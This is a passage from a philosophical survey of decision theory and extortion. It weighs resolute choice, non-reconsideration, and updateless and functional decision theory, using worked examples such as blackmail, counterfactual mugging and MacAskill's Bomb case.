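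Hammond took this to count against such preferences. Etchart-Vincent points out that someone could instead keep the preferences and, like a resolute chooser, consider more than what lies ahead. The theorem shows that these principles conflict, but not which of them to give up.

Some defenders say that separability is part of being consistent, because the same options should lead to the same choice however the person came to face them. McClennen replies that people have disagreed about this for forty years, so an appeal to intuition won't convince anyone who doesn't already share it. Defenders also argue that past decisions can affect what someone does only through their present preferences. McClennen accepts that past decisions can't directly affect present choices, but says that a person can now have a reason to follow an earlier plan, because they do better by being someone who follows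 such plans.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends a form of separability, on which the rationality of an option can't depend on parts of the decision tree that the person can no longer reach. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which someone prefers to make, that leaves them with what they started with and less money. A resolute chooser could escape by planning to stop partway and then stopping, even though they would prefer to make the next trade. Gustafsson therefore denies that this is a rational way out. If he is right, a victim under threat can't justify refusing by pointing to the extorters who would have left them alone.

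This principle seems more plausible when someone acts alone than when others respond to how they choose. A lone chooser who ignores the past usually loses nobody's trust and attracts no extorters. But an extortion victim's willingness to ignore the past is what makes the threat profitable. A defender of the act-by-act view can accept this and repeat that it was a reason for the victim to become resolute, not a reason to refuse now.

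### Acting against one's preferences, or changing them

Critics also ask what a resolute person wants when the time comes to act. If the person still prefers to abandon the plan, following it means acting against their preferences, which many theorists regard as irrational. If the person now prefers to follow it, they are just doing what they want, and it isn't clear what resoluteness adds.

The economist Mark Machina developed a theory much like McClennen's in which preferences take account of risks the person has already run. As Lotito quotes him, such a risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it still matters. Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either. Once one child has won, the other can't reasonably ask for another toss on the grounds that their mother prefers tossing coins. Her refusal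 is consistent with her preferences, because she wanted each child to have a fair chance and both have had one.

It's hard to say the same of the extortion victim. It accepted a one-in-ten risk of being threatened in return for a nine-in-ten chance of being left alone. But it maximizes expected utility and cares only about the 10 and the 50, so having taken that risk doesn't make losing 50 any more attractive.

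Wlodek Rabinowicz tried to combine the two approaches in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). His "wise" chooser predicts their later choices, as a sophisticated chooser does, but recognizes that adopting a plan may change what they will want. They can then choose a plan that they wouldn't have carried out with their original preferences. A wise victim would resolve to refuse only if they expected the resolution to make them prefer refusing. This avoids the charge of acting against one's preferences, but it doesn't help a victim whose preferences stay the same.

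McClennen wanted to avoid relying on such a change. He said that resolute people choose as if they valued carrying out their plans, but do so because it helps them achieve their other aims. If they just happened to enjoy keeping resolutions, nobody would need a new theory of rationality to explain their behavior.

Piper goes further in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, from the same book, and argues that resolute choice can be justified even when it doesn't benefit both selves. Her argument rests on a Kantian view of rationality, and she thinks it can also apply to what someone would have resolved if they had considered the matter. If she is right, the threatened victim no longer needs to show that their later self gains. But McClennen resisted separating resolute choice from its practical benefits, and someone who cares only about those benefits has no obvious reason to accept Piper's argument.

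### How many people choose resolutely

Some people seem to behave like resolute choosers. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (working paper 2007, journal article 2009), Hey and Lotito tested 50 students at the University of York with twelve decision trees, several of which resembled the example above. In one, students could choose a gamble with a 25 percent chance of £31 and a 75 percent chance of £1. Or they could choose a gamble with a 75 percent chance of nothing and a 25 percent chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of £50.

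The students chose what to do in each tree and bid for the right to play it. They had 15 minutes to practice and bid on each set of four trees. In each group of five, one student drew a numbered ball from a bag to pick a tree, and the experimenters sold that tree to the highest bidder for the amount of the second-highest bid. Everyone received £20 for taking part.

The bids were useful because people can make the same choice for different reasons. Naive people, whom McClennen would call myopic, value a tree as if they would follow the plan they like best, even if they will later abandon it. Sophisticated people take their later choice into account when they bid. Hey and Lotito estimated each student's preferences from their 24 bids and decisions, allowing for error, and then worked out which type fitted the student best.

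| Best-fitting type | All 50 students | The 28 who clearly departed from expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25 | 15 |
| Resolute | 20 | 12 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 1 |

The results for the 28 students are more informative, because the three types don't differ for someone who maximizes expected utility. Hey and Lotito were surprised to find so many resolute people and so few sophisticated ones. They suggested that the long practice periods had given students time to work out a strategy and see the value of sticking to it.

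Nobody told the students to make a commitment, and the experimenters inferred their plans instead of observing them. Some of the classifications were also close calls. Most importantly for extortion, a resolute student only had to take a gamble instead of a certain £30, which is much easier than accepting a certain loss of 50 when paying 10 would prevent it.

Other tasks can produce very different proportions. In Georgalos (2016), people chose investments without knowing the exact probabilities. Most of those whose choices were sensitive to this uncertainty were sophisticated, and only a few were naive or resolute. People may be resolute in some situations and not in others, so these experiments don't show how many would refuse an extorter.

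### Bratman on plans and regret

A resolute person may compare the alternatives again, see that departing from the plan would be better now, and follow the plan anyway. Michael Bratman and Richard Holton instead think it can be rational not to reopen the question, an approach called non-reconsideration.

Bratman points out that people have limited time and need to coordinate with each other and with their future selves. They can't do this if they keep reopening their plans, so he thinks there is rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the benefit with John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God is neither better nor worse than saving Isaac, and the two aren't equally good either. Abraham could reasonably set out for the mountain and then reasonably turn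 back on reaching it. But he would have damaged his son's trust for nothing, so it would have been better never to set out. Abraham avoids this if he treats his first decision as settled.

Bratman also proposes a no-regret condition, under which people should generally not abandon a plan if they would regret doing so at the plan's end. This helps with Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can take $10,000 to turn it up one setting permanently. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers to go one higher. But the highest settings are excruciating, and he would give up all the money to return to 0. If he plans to stop at a bearable setting, he should stop there, because someone who keeps making exceptions will end up in agony and regret it.

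In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman argued that the toxin case is different, and that a person who has received the million dollars shouldn't drink. They won't later regret leaving the toxin alone, but if they drink it, they can expect to look back and think it achieved nothing. A rational person can see this beforehand, so Bratman agrees with Kavka that such a person can't form the intention to drink and therefore can't win the money.

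The no-regret condition similarly favors paying a one-off demand. A victim that pays loses 10 and has no reason to wish it had lost 50, whereas one that refuses will probably wish it had paid. The victim may regret that its resolution didn't deter the extorter, but it would have that regret either way.

Bratman's condition supports refusing more strongly when an extorter comes back repeatedly. A victim who pays 10 on ten occasions loses 100, and may well regret not refusing at the start, when the loss would have been 50. But someone who decides act by act and expects the later demands would also refuse the first one. So the condition is most useful to a victim who keeps treating each demand as the last.

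According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers agree that the self-torturer should stop at some point, but they don't agree about whether to drink the toxin. Even in the self-torturer's case, resoluteness may not be essential. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman compare him to someone who takes a break from writing a memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never prevents that person from finishing the memo, but too many seconds will. The person needs to stop in time, and can do that without having planned the exact moment.

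Chrisoula Andreou, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, also begins *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) with choices that add up to a bad outcome, and considers both external binding and resoluteness as ways of dealing with them. A single act of extortion is different, because the victim faces one demand rather than a series of tiny concessions that add up to a fortune, and it clearly prefers losing 10 to losing 50. The strongest arguments for resoluteness in cases like the self-torturer's therefore don't apply to a single act of extortion.

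According to Andreou's 2025 revision of the entry, Bratman has also moved away from the idea that rational people act against their current preferences. His more recent work suggests that when rationality requires someone to stick to a plan, there may be rational pressure on them to change those preferences. This brings him closer to Rabinowicz, though his claim is about what people should prefer rather than what they will prefer.

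### Holton on resolutions

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Holton focuses on resolutions, which are intentions formed partly to withstand desires people expect to have later. For example, someone might resolve to go running every morning because they know they will want to stay in bed. When the alarm goes off, they may be able to think of good reasons to stay there. If they reconsider, they may sincerely conclude that one missed run doesn't matter. Holton thinks it can be rational for them to get up without reconsidering.

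Leaving the question closed avoids some of the difficulty with resolute choice. The runner gets up without reconsidering whether staying in bed would be best, so they may not have formed a new judgment for their action to contradict.

Holton thinks people should sometimes reconsider their resolutions, and he proposes rules of thumb for when. People should tend not to reconsider a resolution while they are facing the very desires it was meant to overcome, or when they are in no condition to think clearly. They should be more willing to reconsider if they get relevant new information, especially if circumstances have changed so much that the resolution no longer serves its purpose. The rules govern a general tendency, so following them may occasionally lead to a mistake.

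An extortion victim's resolution never to pay fits this description well, because the victim makes it expecting to want to pay when threatened. A sudden demand with a deadline also makes it hard to think clearly. Under Holton's rules, the victim has good reason not to reopen the question.

But the runner and the victim need protection from different things. The runner's judgment is unreliable at six in the morning, and they will probably be glad later that they ignored it. A frightened victim might also misjudge how bad the threat is, or trust an extorter who will be back next week. But if the victim is calm and has the facts right, it will lose 10 by paying and 50 by refusing. Reconsidering wouldn't distort its judgment, so the resolution would keep it from reaching a correct conclusion about what is best for it now.

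A tendency not to reconsider could still be worth having because extorters avoid people who have it. This reason differs from the one that supports the runner, and it raises again the question of whether a useful tendency makes each act that comes from it rational.

### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a well-known version of this objection in the 1950s, against utilitarians who thought people should follow the rules that generally have the best results, even when breaking one would have better results. Smart thought this was rule worship. If a rule matters only because of the good it does, there seems to be no point in following it when it does harm. Someone could say the same to a victim who gives up 40 to keep to a policy that was supposed to save it money.

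McClennen answers with a distinction from John Rawls. Some rules summarize past experience, such as "leave early on Fridays because the traffic is bad". People can ignore that one if they know the road is clear. Other rules define a practice, and taking part in it means giving up the right to decide each case on its merits. In Rawls's example, a baseball batter can't ask for a fourth strike on the grounds that it would be best on the whole.

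This is a good reply when people depend on each other to follow the rule. If A exploits B whenever A would benefit, they have no practice of cooperating for A to depart from. But a victim's private resolution not to pay isn't much like the rules of baseball. The extorter hasn't agreed to it, and nobody will say that a victim who pays has stopped playing the game. The resolution is useful because it affects what extorters expect, and the present extorter has already acted on a mistaken expectation.

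Another reply appeals to non-reconsideration. A runner who doesn't stop to calculate is relying on an earlier decision because calculating again would take too much effort or be unreliable. They aren't choosing a rule over a better result they can clearly see. Relying on an earlier decision also makes sense for a victim that would need days to work out whether the threat was real.

The case for not reopening a settled question is less convincing when the answer is obvious. The victim knew when it made its resolution that it would lose 50 by refusing a threat and 10 by paying, so it doesn't need to reconsider to know that it would lose less by paying. Leaving the question closed can only stop it from acting on that knowledge. Non-reconsideration then looks much like resolute choice and needs the same defense, that the rationality of an act can depend on the policy behind it.

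### Who supplies the new information

Nearly everyone who defends keeping commitments makes an exception for new information. This is fairly harmless for a runner checking the weather or a saver watching the stock market, because no one is producing that information to change their minds. But an extorter wants its victim to reconsider, and if it knows what would lead the victim to do so, it can try to supply it.

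Suppose the extorter in the earlier case could spend 5 instead of 3 and prepare a threat that would cost the victim 500. The victim has resolved never to pay, but will reopen the question and pay if it stands to lose more than 100. The extorter can spend 5, demand 10 and come out 5 ahead. The exception meant to protect the victim from a disaster has therefore given the extorter a reason to threaten one.

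Refusing without exception is dangerous too. When refusing costs 500 and paying costs 10, refusing is the better policy only if refusers receive less than a fiftieth as many threats as payers. With a loss of 50, less than a fifth as many was enough. A victim that would never reconsider, whatever the stakes, is relying on extorters to misread it very rarely.

McClennen's exception for new information isn't specific enough to settle this. The victim may not have expected a threat of 500, but it already knew that extorters prefer frightening threats. If it considered larger threats when it adopted its policy and included them, receiving one gives it no reason to reopen the question. If it had never imagined that anyone could do so much damage, it has learned something about the policy itself. Under pressure, the victim may find it hard to reconstruct what it had considered.

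The information doesn't have to be false, either. A kidnapper who sends a photograph of a hostage may tell the family nothing new and only make what they already know harder to ignore. Holton's rules would count this as the kind of pressure the resolution was meant to withstand. But the same photograph might show that the hostage urgently needs medicine, which would be relevant new information. The kidnapper can choose to send it for either reason.

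A better trigger would be evidence that the policy can no longer achieve its purpose. For example, if extorters threaten everyone equally, a policy of refusing doesn't prevent any threats, and the victim has no reason to accept the larger loss to maintain it. But an extorter would like every victim to believe this, and could claim to send threats automatically, without considering who will pay. If victims gave in whenever they heard this claim, extorters would have a reason to make it even when it was false.

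The victim has to consider where the evidence came from and who would benefit from a change of mind. Police records showing that a gang threatens payers and refusers equally are better grounds for reopening the question than a message from the gang. Deciding which sources to trust is easier before there is a deadline. The victim can also ask beforehand whether it would want extorters to know that a particular kind of evidence would change its mind. If not, that evidence is a poor reason to reopen the question, even when it is true.

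This test will sometimes make the victim ignore an honest warning. The victim also has to do more than Holton's runner, because it must read a message and judge its source without reconsidering whether to pay. Under the test, the choice of trigger depends on how extorters in general would respond to it, including those who will never make a threat. A victim that accepts this way of choosing triggers has little reason to reject it when choosing whether to pay, whereas a defender of the act-by-act view will reject it in both cases.

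## Updateless decision theory and choosing a policy in advance

Resolute choice and non-reconsideration both require people to stick to an earlier decision, so they don't apply to a victim who never thought about extortion until the demand arrived. A policy is a rule that fixes an act for every situation an agent might face. Under updateless choice, even this victim should follow the policy that would have been best by their earlier probabilities, whether or not they ever adopted it.

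### Scoring policies instead of acts

An updateless agent begins by listing the policies it could follow. It scores each one with the probabilities it had before it learned which situation it is in. Then it looks up what the best policy prescribes for its actual situation, and does that. The score of a policy π is an expected utility like any other:

EU(π) = Σ P_π(o) · U(o)

Here P_π(o) is the agent's earlier estimate of the probability that outcome o occurs if its policy is π. In its actual situation x, the agent performs π*(x), where π* is the policy with the highest score.

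An updateless agent uses its observation, x, only to look up which action its policy prescribes. The observation doesn't change the policy's score. An agent that decides act by act first discards every outcome that x rules out, then compares only the outcomes that remain.

In the earlier extortion case, extorters threaten every payer and a tenth of refusers. Paying has an expected value of −10 and refusing −5, so an updateless victim refuses. It refuses even after it is threatened, when it knows that it is in that tenth and will lose 50.

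An updateless agent can still use new evidence, because its policy can make its actions depend on what it learns. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that someone who used to expect to like avocado sandwiches best, and has since found that they prefer hummus, would have to order the avocado. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless theories, replied in his comments on the essay that the best policy by the old probabilities is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like, which in this case is hummus. Updateless choice departs from ordinary choice only when what the agent would do in one situation affects how likely another situation is, or what happens there. This happens in extortion, because extorters respond to their targets' policies.

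### A coin that has already landed

Counterfactual mugging shows the difference without a threat. An honest and highly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives a person 10,000 only if it predicts that the person would have paid 100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the 100.

Paying now brings the person nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of 0. An updateless person therefore pays. Paying is the better policy even with an imperfect predictor, as long as it is equally accurate for payers and refusers and is right more than 50.5 percent of the time.

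Paying benefits the person only in the case where the coin landed the other way, which they know did not happen. Similarly, refusing benefits the extortion victim only in the cases where no threat is made.

### Paying the driver

Decision theorists usually call Parfit's case of the stranded driver "Parfit's hitchhiker", and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assign numbers to it in *Functional Decision Theory*. In their version, being left in the desert means death, which would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The ride costs $1,000, payable from a cash machine on arrival, and the person offering it detects lies with 99 percent accuracy.

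Suppose the driver predicts correctly 99 percent of the time, whether or not the hitchhiker's policy is to pay. A hitchhiker whose policy is to pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. One whose policy is not to pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. An updateless hitchhiker therefore pays at the cash machine, and with these stakes would pay even if the driver's predictions were only slightly better than chance.

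Gauthier's 1994 test gives the same answer, because a hitchhiker who pays is still far better off than one who never made the agreement. The two approaches give different answers in Gauthier's case of the unlucky harvest. An unconditional promise to help the neighbor was worth 6.4 in advance and no promise was worth 5, so an updateless farmer makes the promise and keeps it, even when bad luck leaves him with 0. Updateless choice also evaluates assurances and threats in the same way.

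### From Dai's post to functional decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in a 2009 LessWrong post. Yudkowsky and Soares cite it as a forerunner of their functional decision theory, along with work by several philosophers, including the paper in which Gauthier gave up his defense of threats. Demski describes functional decision theory as an umbrella term for related theories and regards Dai's as the more concrete version.

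Functional decision theory adds an account of why an agent's policy and other people's predictions of it are correlated. It holds that an agent chooses the output of a decision procedure, and that other people may have modeled the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, but both will show the same number if they work properly. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and a good prediction of an agent is related to the agent's choice in the same way.

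Their opening example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. They choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about, recommends defecting because the agent can't affect what her twin does. Under functional decision theory, she asks which choice their shared reasoning should lead to. If it leads to cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000.

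The formal difference is small. Causal decision theory picks the act a that maximizes

E(V | do(Act = a), x)

where V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" means supposing that the agent performs a while holding fixed everything that the act doesn't cause. Functional decision theory picks the a that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

which means supposing that the procedure returns a when given x, and letting everything that depends on this output change with it. That includes accurate predictions made years before. Mere correlations don't count. If a genetic lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, refraining from smoking is pointless, because the lesion hasn't modeled anybody's decision.

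Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would prefer their theory's agent to choose a whole policy, as an updateless agent does. They have it choose single outputs to keep the explanation simple, and think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

### The blackmail program

The blackmail case resembles the extortion case, with larger sums. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and the victim receives a letter when it runs.

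A victim who follows causal decision theory pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A victim who follows functional decision theory considers what would happen if their decision procedure responded to the letter by refusing. The blackmailer modeled that procedure, so in that case she would probably have predicted the refusal and never run the program.

That supposition leads the victim who follows functional decision theory to refuse. They let the probability of the threat vary with the answer they consider, whereas a victim who follows causal decision theory treats the threat as certain either way. Both otherwise calculate expected utility in the ordinary way.

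| Policy | Chance of a threat | Loss if threatened | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse, blackmailer errs 0.09% of the time | 0.09% | $1,000,000 | $900 |
| Refuse, blackmailer errs 0.11% of the time | 0.11% | $1,000,000 | $1,100 |
| Refuse, threat comes regardless | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The theory therefore recommends refusing only if the blackmailer's error rate is low enough. The victim refuses at a rate of 0.09 percent, even knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and the files will come out, but pays at a slightly higher rate. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the higher rate as 0.011 percent, which must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average.) The hitchhiker needed a driver who was barely better than chance, because the hitchhiker risks $1,000 to gain a million. The blackmail victim risks a million to save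 $1,000, so this victim needs a blackmailer who almost never wrongly expects a refuser to pay.

If the threat would have come regardless of the victim's policy, refusing has no advantage and an updateless victim pays. In the earlier extortion case, suppose a share f of extorters threaten everyone, and the rest threaten all payers and a tenth of refusers. A refuser then receives a threat with probability f + 0.1(1 − f). Refusing is the better policy only if this probability is below 0.2, which requires that fewer than about one in nine extorters threaten everyone. A victim that could reliably recognize the extorters who threaten everyone could pay them and refuse the others, though the others would then have a reason to imitate them.

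A prediction can also be accurate without giving the victim any reason to pay. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. If she pays after getting the letter, she can therefore conclude that she has no termites. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, so it recommends paying. But paying doesn't prevent termites, and if the chance of termites is 10 percent, a policy of paying costs her $900 on average. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend refusing.

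### A good kind of agent and a good act

Schwarz thinks a victim who has received the letter should pay. He grants that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life might have reason to build one that refuses. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have shown at most that it is good to be the kind of agent that refuses, and that they mistake this for a reason to think refusing is a good act.

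One of Schwarz's readers answered that refusers do better on average, because the situations in which they do worse are rarer than those in which they do better. Schwarz replied that average success across a population is the wrong test. He would compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". This test leaves out much of what matters in extortion, where the problem arises because of how the extorter expects the victim to answer. But this again shows that refusing is a useful policy, which Schwarz doesn't dispute.

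MacAskill suggests applying causal decision theory separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might want to evaluate, and accepting that the verdicts can differ. It may be best to be the kind of person who refuses blackmail, even though refusing is the wrong act. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran took a similar view in a comment on Schmied's essay. He thinks causal decision theory correctly identifies the rational act and functional decision theory the rational procedure, and that Newcomb's problem shows the two can conflict, much as act and rule utilitarianism do.

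Defenders of functional decision theory want a single verdict on procedures, policies and acts. Demski holds that the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should recommend the best acts, a claim much like Gauthier's Inheritance Principle. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas causal decision theory recommends that people stop using it in future problems of this kind if they can. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory, because she would get more of what she wanted. They think it would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory from their children.

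MacAskill answers that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, her parents would hope she followed a different theory. Schwarz gives another example, Newcomb's Revenge, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. A demon offers the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one, but puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem. Those who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000, and those who would have taken two get $1,001,000.

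Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's Revenge isn't fair in this sense, because its demon rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see why this is less fair than the original Newcomb problem, in which a demon rewards people for being disposed to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no precise definition of fairness.

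A commenter on Schwarz's post replied, more practically, that people often reward others for seeming trustworthy and hardly ever punish them for it. If that is right, the case for refusing extortion can do without a general definition of fairness, as long as refusers avoid more harm than they attract. Whether they do depends on how extorters behave.

Another of Schwarz's examples is harder to dismiss because it involves no demon. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he is glad to exist and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. So under the theory he should have children and be miserable. He has to suppose that everyone who follows the theory, including his father, chooses as he does, and so he must accept misery for the sake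 of his own birth, which happened long ago and can't be undone.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's best-known objection to functional decision theory is a case called Bomb. A person must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take it. A long-dead predictor, who errs only once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there because she predicted that they would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that they would take the left-hand box, she would have put nothing in it. The person is alone in the universe and will never encounter another prediction. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory implies that they should take the left-hand box.

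Taking the left-hand box, even on seeing a bomb there, is the better policy when scored in advance, unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Someone with this policy almost always finds the left-hand box empty and loses nothing, while someone who would take the right-hand box almost always loses $100.

MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for the basic requirement that a person who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. An extortion victim who is certain about the 10 and the 50 also violates it by refusing.

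A reply to MacAskill points out that his objection depends on how the predictor made her prediction. Suppose she simulated the person looking at an *empty* left-hand box. They would obviously take it, so if they now see a bomb, she made a mistake. Nothing they do on seeing a bomb could have affected her prediction, so updateless choice tells them to pay the $100. The objection works only if she predicted what they would do on seeing a bomb. Schmied rewrote the case to make this explicit.

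Demski accepts that the person should take the bomb in that version. He compares someone who complains about this to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favor, loses, and decides that the bet was irrational. He also thinks a decision problem should always specify how people come to be in it, because policies are scored on the whole process. In game theory's terms, updateless choice means choosing the best strategy for the entire game, without backward induction's requirement that each later part also be played in the best way.

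The comparison with the gambler is incomplete because a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back, while the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski can correctly reply that anyone whose policy is to pay would almost certainly have faced the bomb and lost the $100, but MacAskill asked about the act of paying rather than the policy.

Bomb is also less of a problem for the updateless view than ordinary extortion in one respect, because defenders can say that its terrible outcome will practically never happen. In ordinary extortion, if extorters misread one refuser in ten, many refusers will knowingly lose 50.

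The view has an even less welcome result for Kavka's nation. In the earlier example, a sincere threat to retaliate cut the expected harm from 20 to 2. If the nation judges policies by expected harm alone, updateless choice requires it to retaliate after an attack, killing millions of people to carry out a threat that has already failed to deter. A defender could add a prohibition on such killing to the nation's values, but the nation would then lose the deterrent, as Kavka's good leader did.

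### Being the simulation

Some people who defend refusing blackmail suggest that a person reading the blackmailer's letter might be a hypothetical version of the victim inside the blackmailer's model. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

The suggestion makes more sense if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that this is the only way to predict people almost perfectly. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which identifies a mind by what it does, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it wasn't the real person. Neal thinks causal decision theory then recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the choice may cause the money to be there. He thinks people should take both boxes if the predictor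 is one that could actually exist, since it would rely on statistical patterns.

The same reasoning applies to the extortion case. Suppose a victim thinks it is the extorter's simulation with probability s. If it is, refusing prevents the threat, and paying means the real victim will lose 10. If it isn't, the victim loses 50 by refusing and 10 by paying. Refusing is therefore better when 50(1 − s) is less than 10, which means s is above 0.8. A victim that thought it equally likely to be real or simulated would pay. So on the act-by-act view, this argument supports refusing only in extreme cases, and human extorters have no such simulations.

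It also requires the simulated victim to care what happens to the real one. Another reply to MacAskill's essay describes someone who cares only about "me, here". Facing the bomb, this person reasons that if they are a simulation, their choice doesn't matter to them, and if they are real, the left-hand box will kill them, so they should take the right-hand one. Updateless decision theory can't represent this person's values, because it scores whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The reply concludes that the objection may succeed for humans, who plausibly do care about themselves in this way, but not for an AI whose designers gave it other values.

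### What counts as having predicted the victim

Real predictors seldom simulate the people whose choices they predict. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and predicts each person's choice from their nationality. This predictor hasn't modeled anybody's reasoning, so under functional decision theory, the prediction seems to count only as a correlation, and taking both boxes seems to be the rational choice. MacAskill thinks the theory then loses much of its appeal, since people who favor taking one box don't usually care how the predictor works.

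The distinction seems right for extortion. A gang that threatens every hospital because most hospitals pay has not considered what this particular hospital will do. The hospital's refusal would not have prevented the threat, so it has no reason to refuse on those grounds. Demski allows for intermediate cases. For example, a tenth of Scots might reason as they do because they all read the same fairy tale as children. One Scot's decision would then be correlated with the decisions of that tenth, which might not be enough to change the prediction.

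MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two calculators compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning on the foreign one, but the same thing in different notation if it has the opposite meaning. He thinks nothing in the machines themselves settles which is the case. He also finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could turn a predictor from one that relies on a correlation into one that models the agent, and so reverse which choice is rational. Demski is less troubled by this, because any theory that compares expected utilities has points at which a tiny change reverses its recommendation.

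Another difficulty is that a procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible. Schwarz notes that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the blackmailer would have made the threat anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that working out what depends on a procedure's output is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, but they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. Schwarz wonders why they need the impossible supposition, since the victim could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that refuses, which is possible.

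*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defense of FDT, argues that taking one box must be the right answer to Newcomb's problem once the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. A victim of extortion can't assume that dependence and has to estimate how closely the extorter examined victims like it. If the estimate is wrong, refusal can be the worse policy even though it seemed better.

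### Which earlier probabilities

Updateless choice also requires deciding which earlier probabilities to use. Suppose someone glimpses the coin in the counterfactual mugging before hearing about the offer. They should pay the 100 according to their probabilities before the glimpse, but keep it according to their probabilities just after, and both sets predate the offer. Demski can say that in textbook cases the problem's description supplies the right probabilities, but a real person faced with the demand has no such description.

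The choice is harder when it depends on a mathematical fact. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the 100 if the digit is odd. Before calculating it, a person might think odd and even equally likely, and a policy of paying would again be worth 4,950. But the digit could never have been different, and someone who could calculate it instantly would never have been in doubt. Schmied thinks MacAskill's proposal and updateless choice lead to different choices in this case. A person who evaluates dispositions after learning the digit gives no weight to the other result, so sees no benefit in being disposed to pay.

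Ordinary evidence causes fewer problems because a policy can include an exception for it, such as the earlier exception for police records showing that extorters threaten everyone equally. The victim can decide whether to include the exception by scoring the policy with and without it, as long as the victim's earlier probabilities were sensible.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, grants that an agent that only wants to maximize expected utility by a given set of probabilities should be updateless. But Soto expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of trapped priors, which are starting beliefs that keep an agent from benefiting from what it later learns. Suppose a victim once estimated that extorters threaten a tenth of refusers, and also believed that all statistics on the subject were the extorters' own propaganda.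 By those probabilities, its best policy is to refuse whatever the statistics show. If extorters in fact threaten every payer and 40 percent of refusers, the victim loses 20 on average by refusing and would lose 10 by paying, but it will keep refusing however much good data it sees.

Soto also expects more coordination failures. If two agents each stick to the policy that looked best before they knew anything about each other, their policies may clash.

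An agent that starts from later probabilities is less likely to be bound by an old mistake, but it loses some of the benefit of choosing a policy in advance. At the extreme, an agent that uses the probabilities it has after reading the threat is deciding act by act. The formula for scoring policies doesn't determine how early or late the starting probabilities should be.

### Reading the theory as one of commitment

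Schmied tries to keep the recommendations while dropping the claim that they are rational in the usual sense. He suggests that people make one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who has made it refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver out of something like loyalty to their past self. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while a separate "commitment theory" would study how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally.

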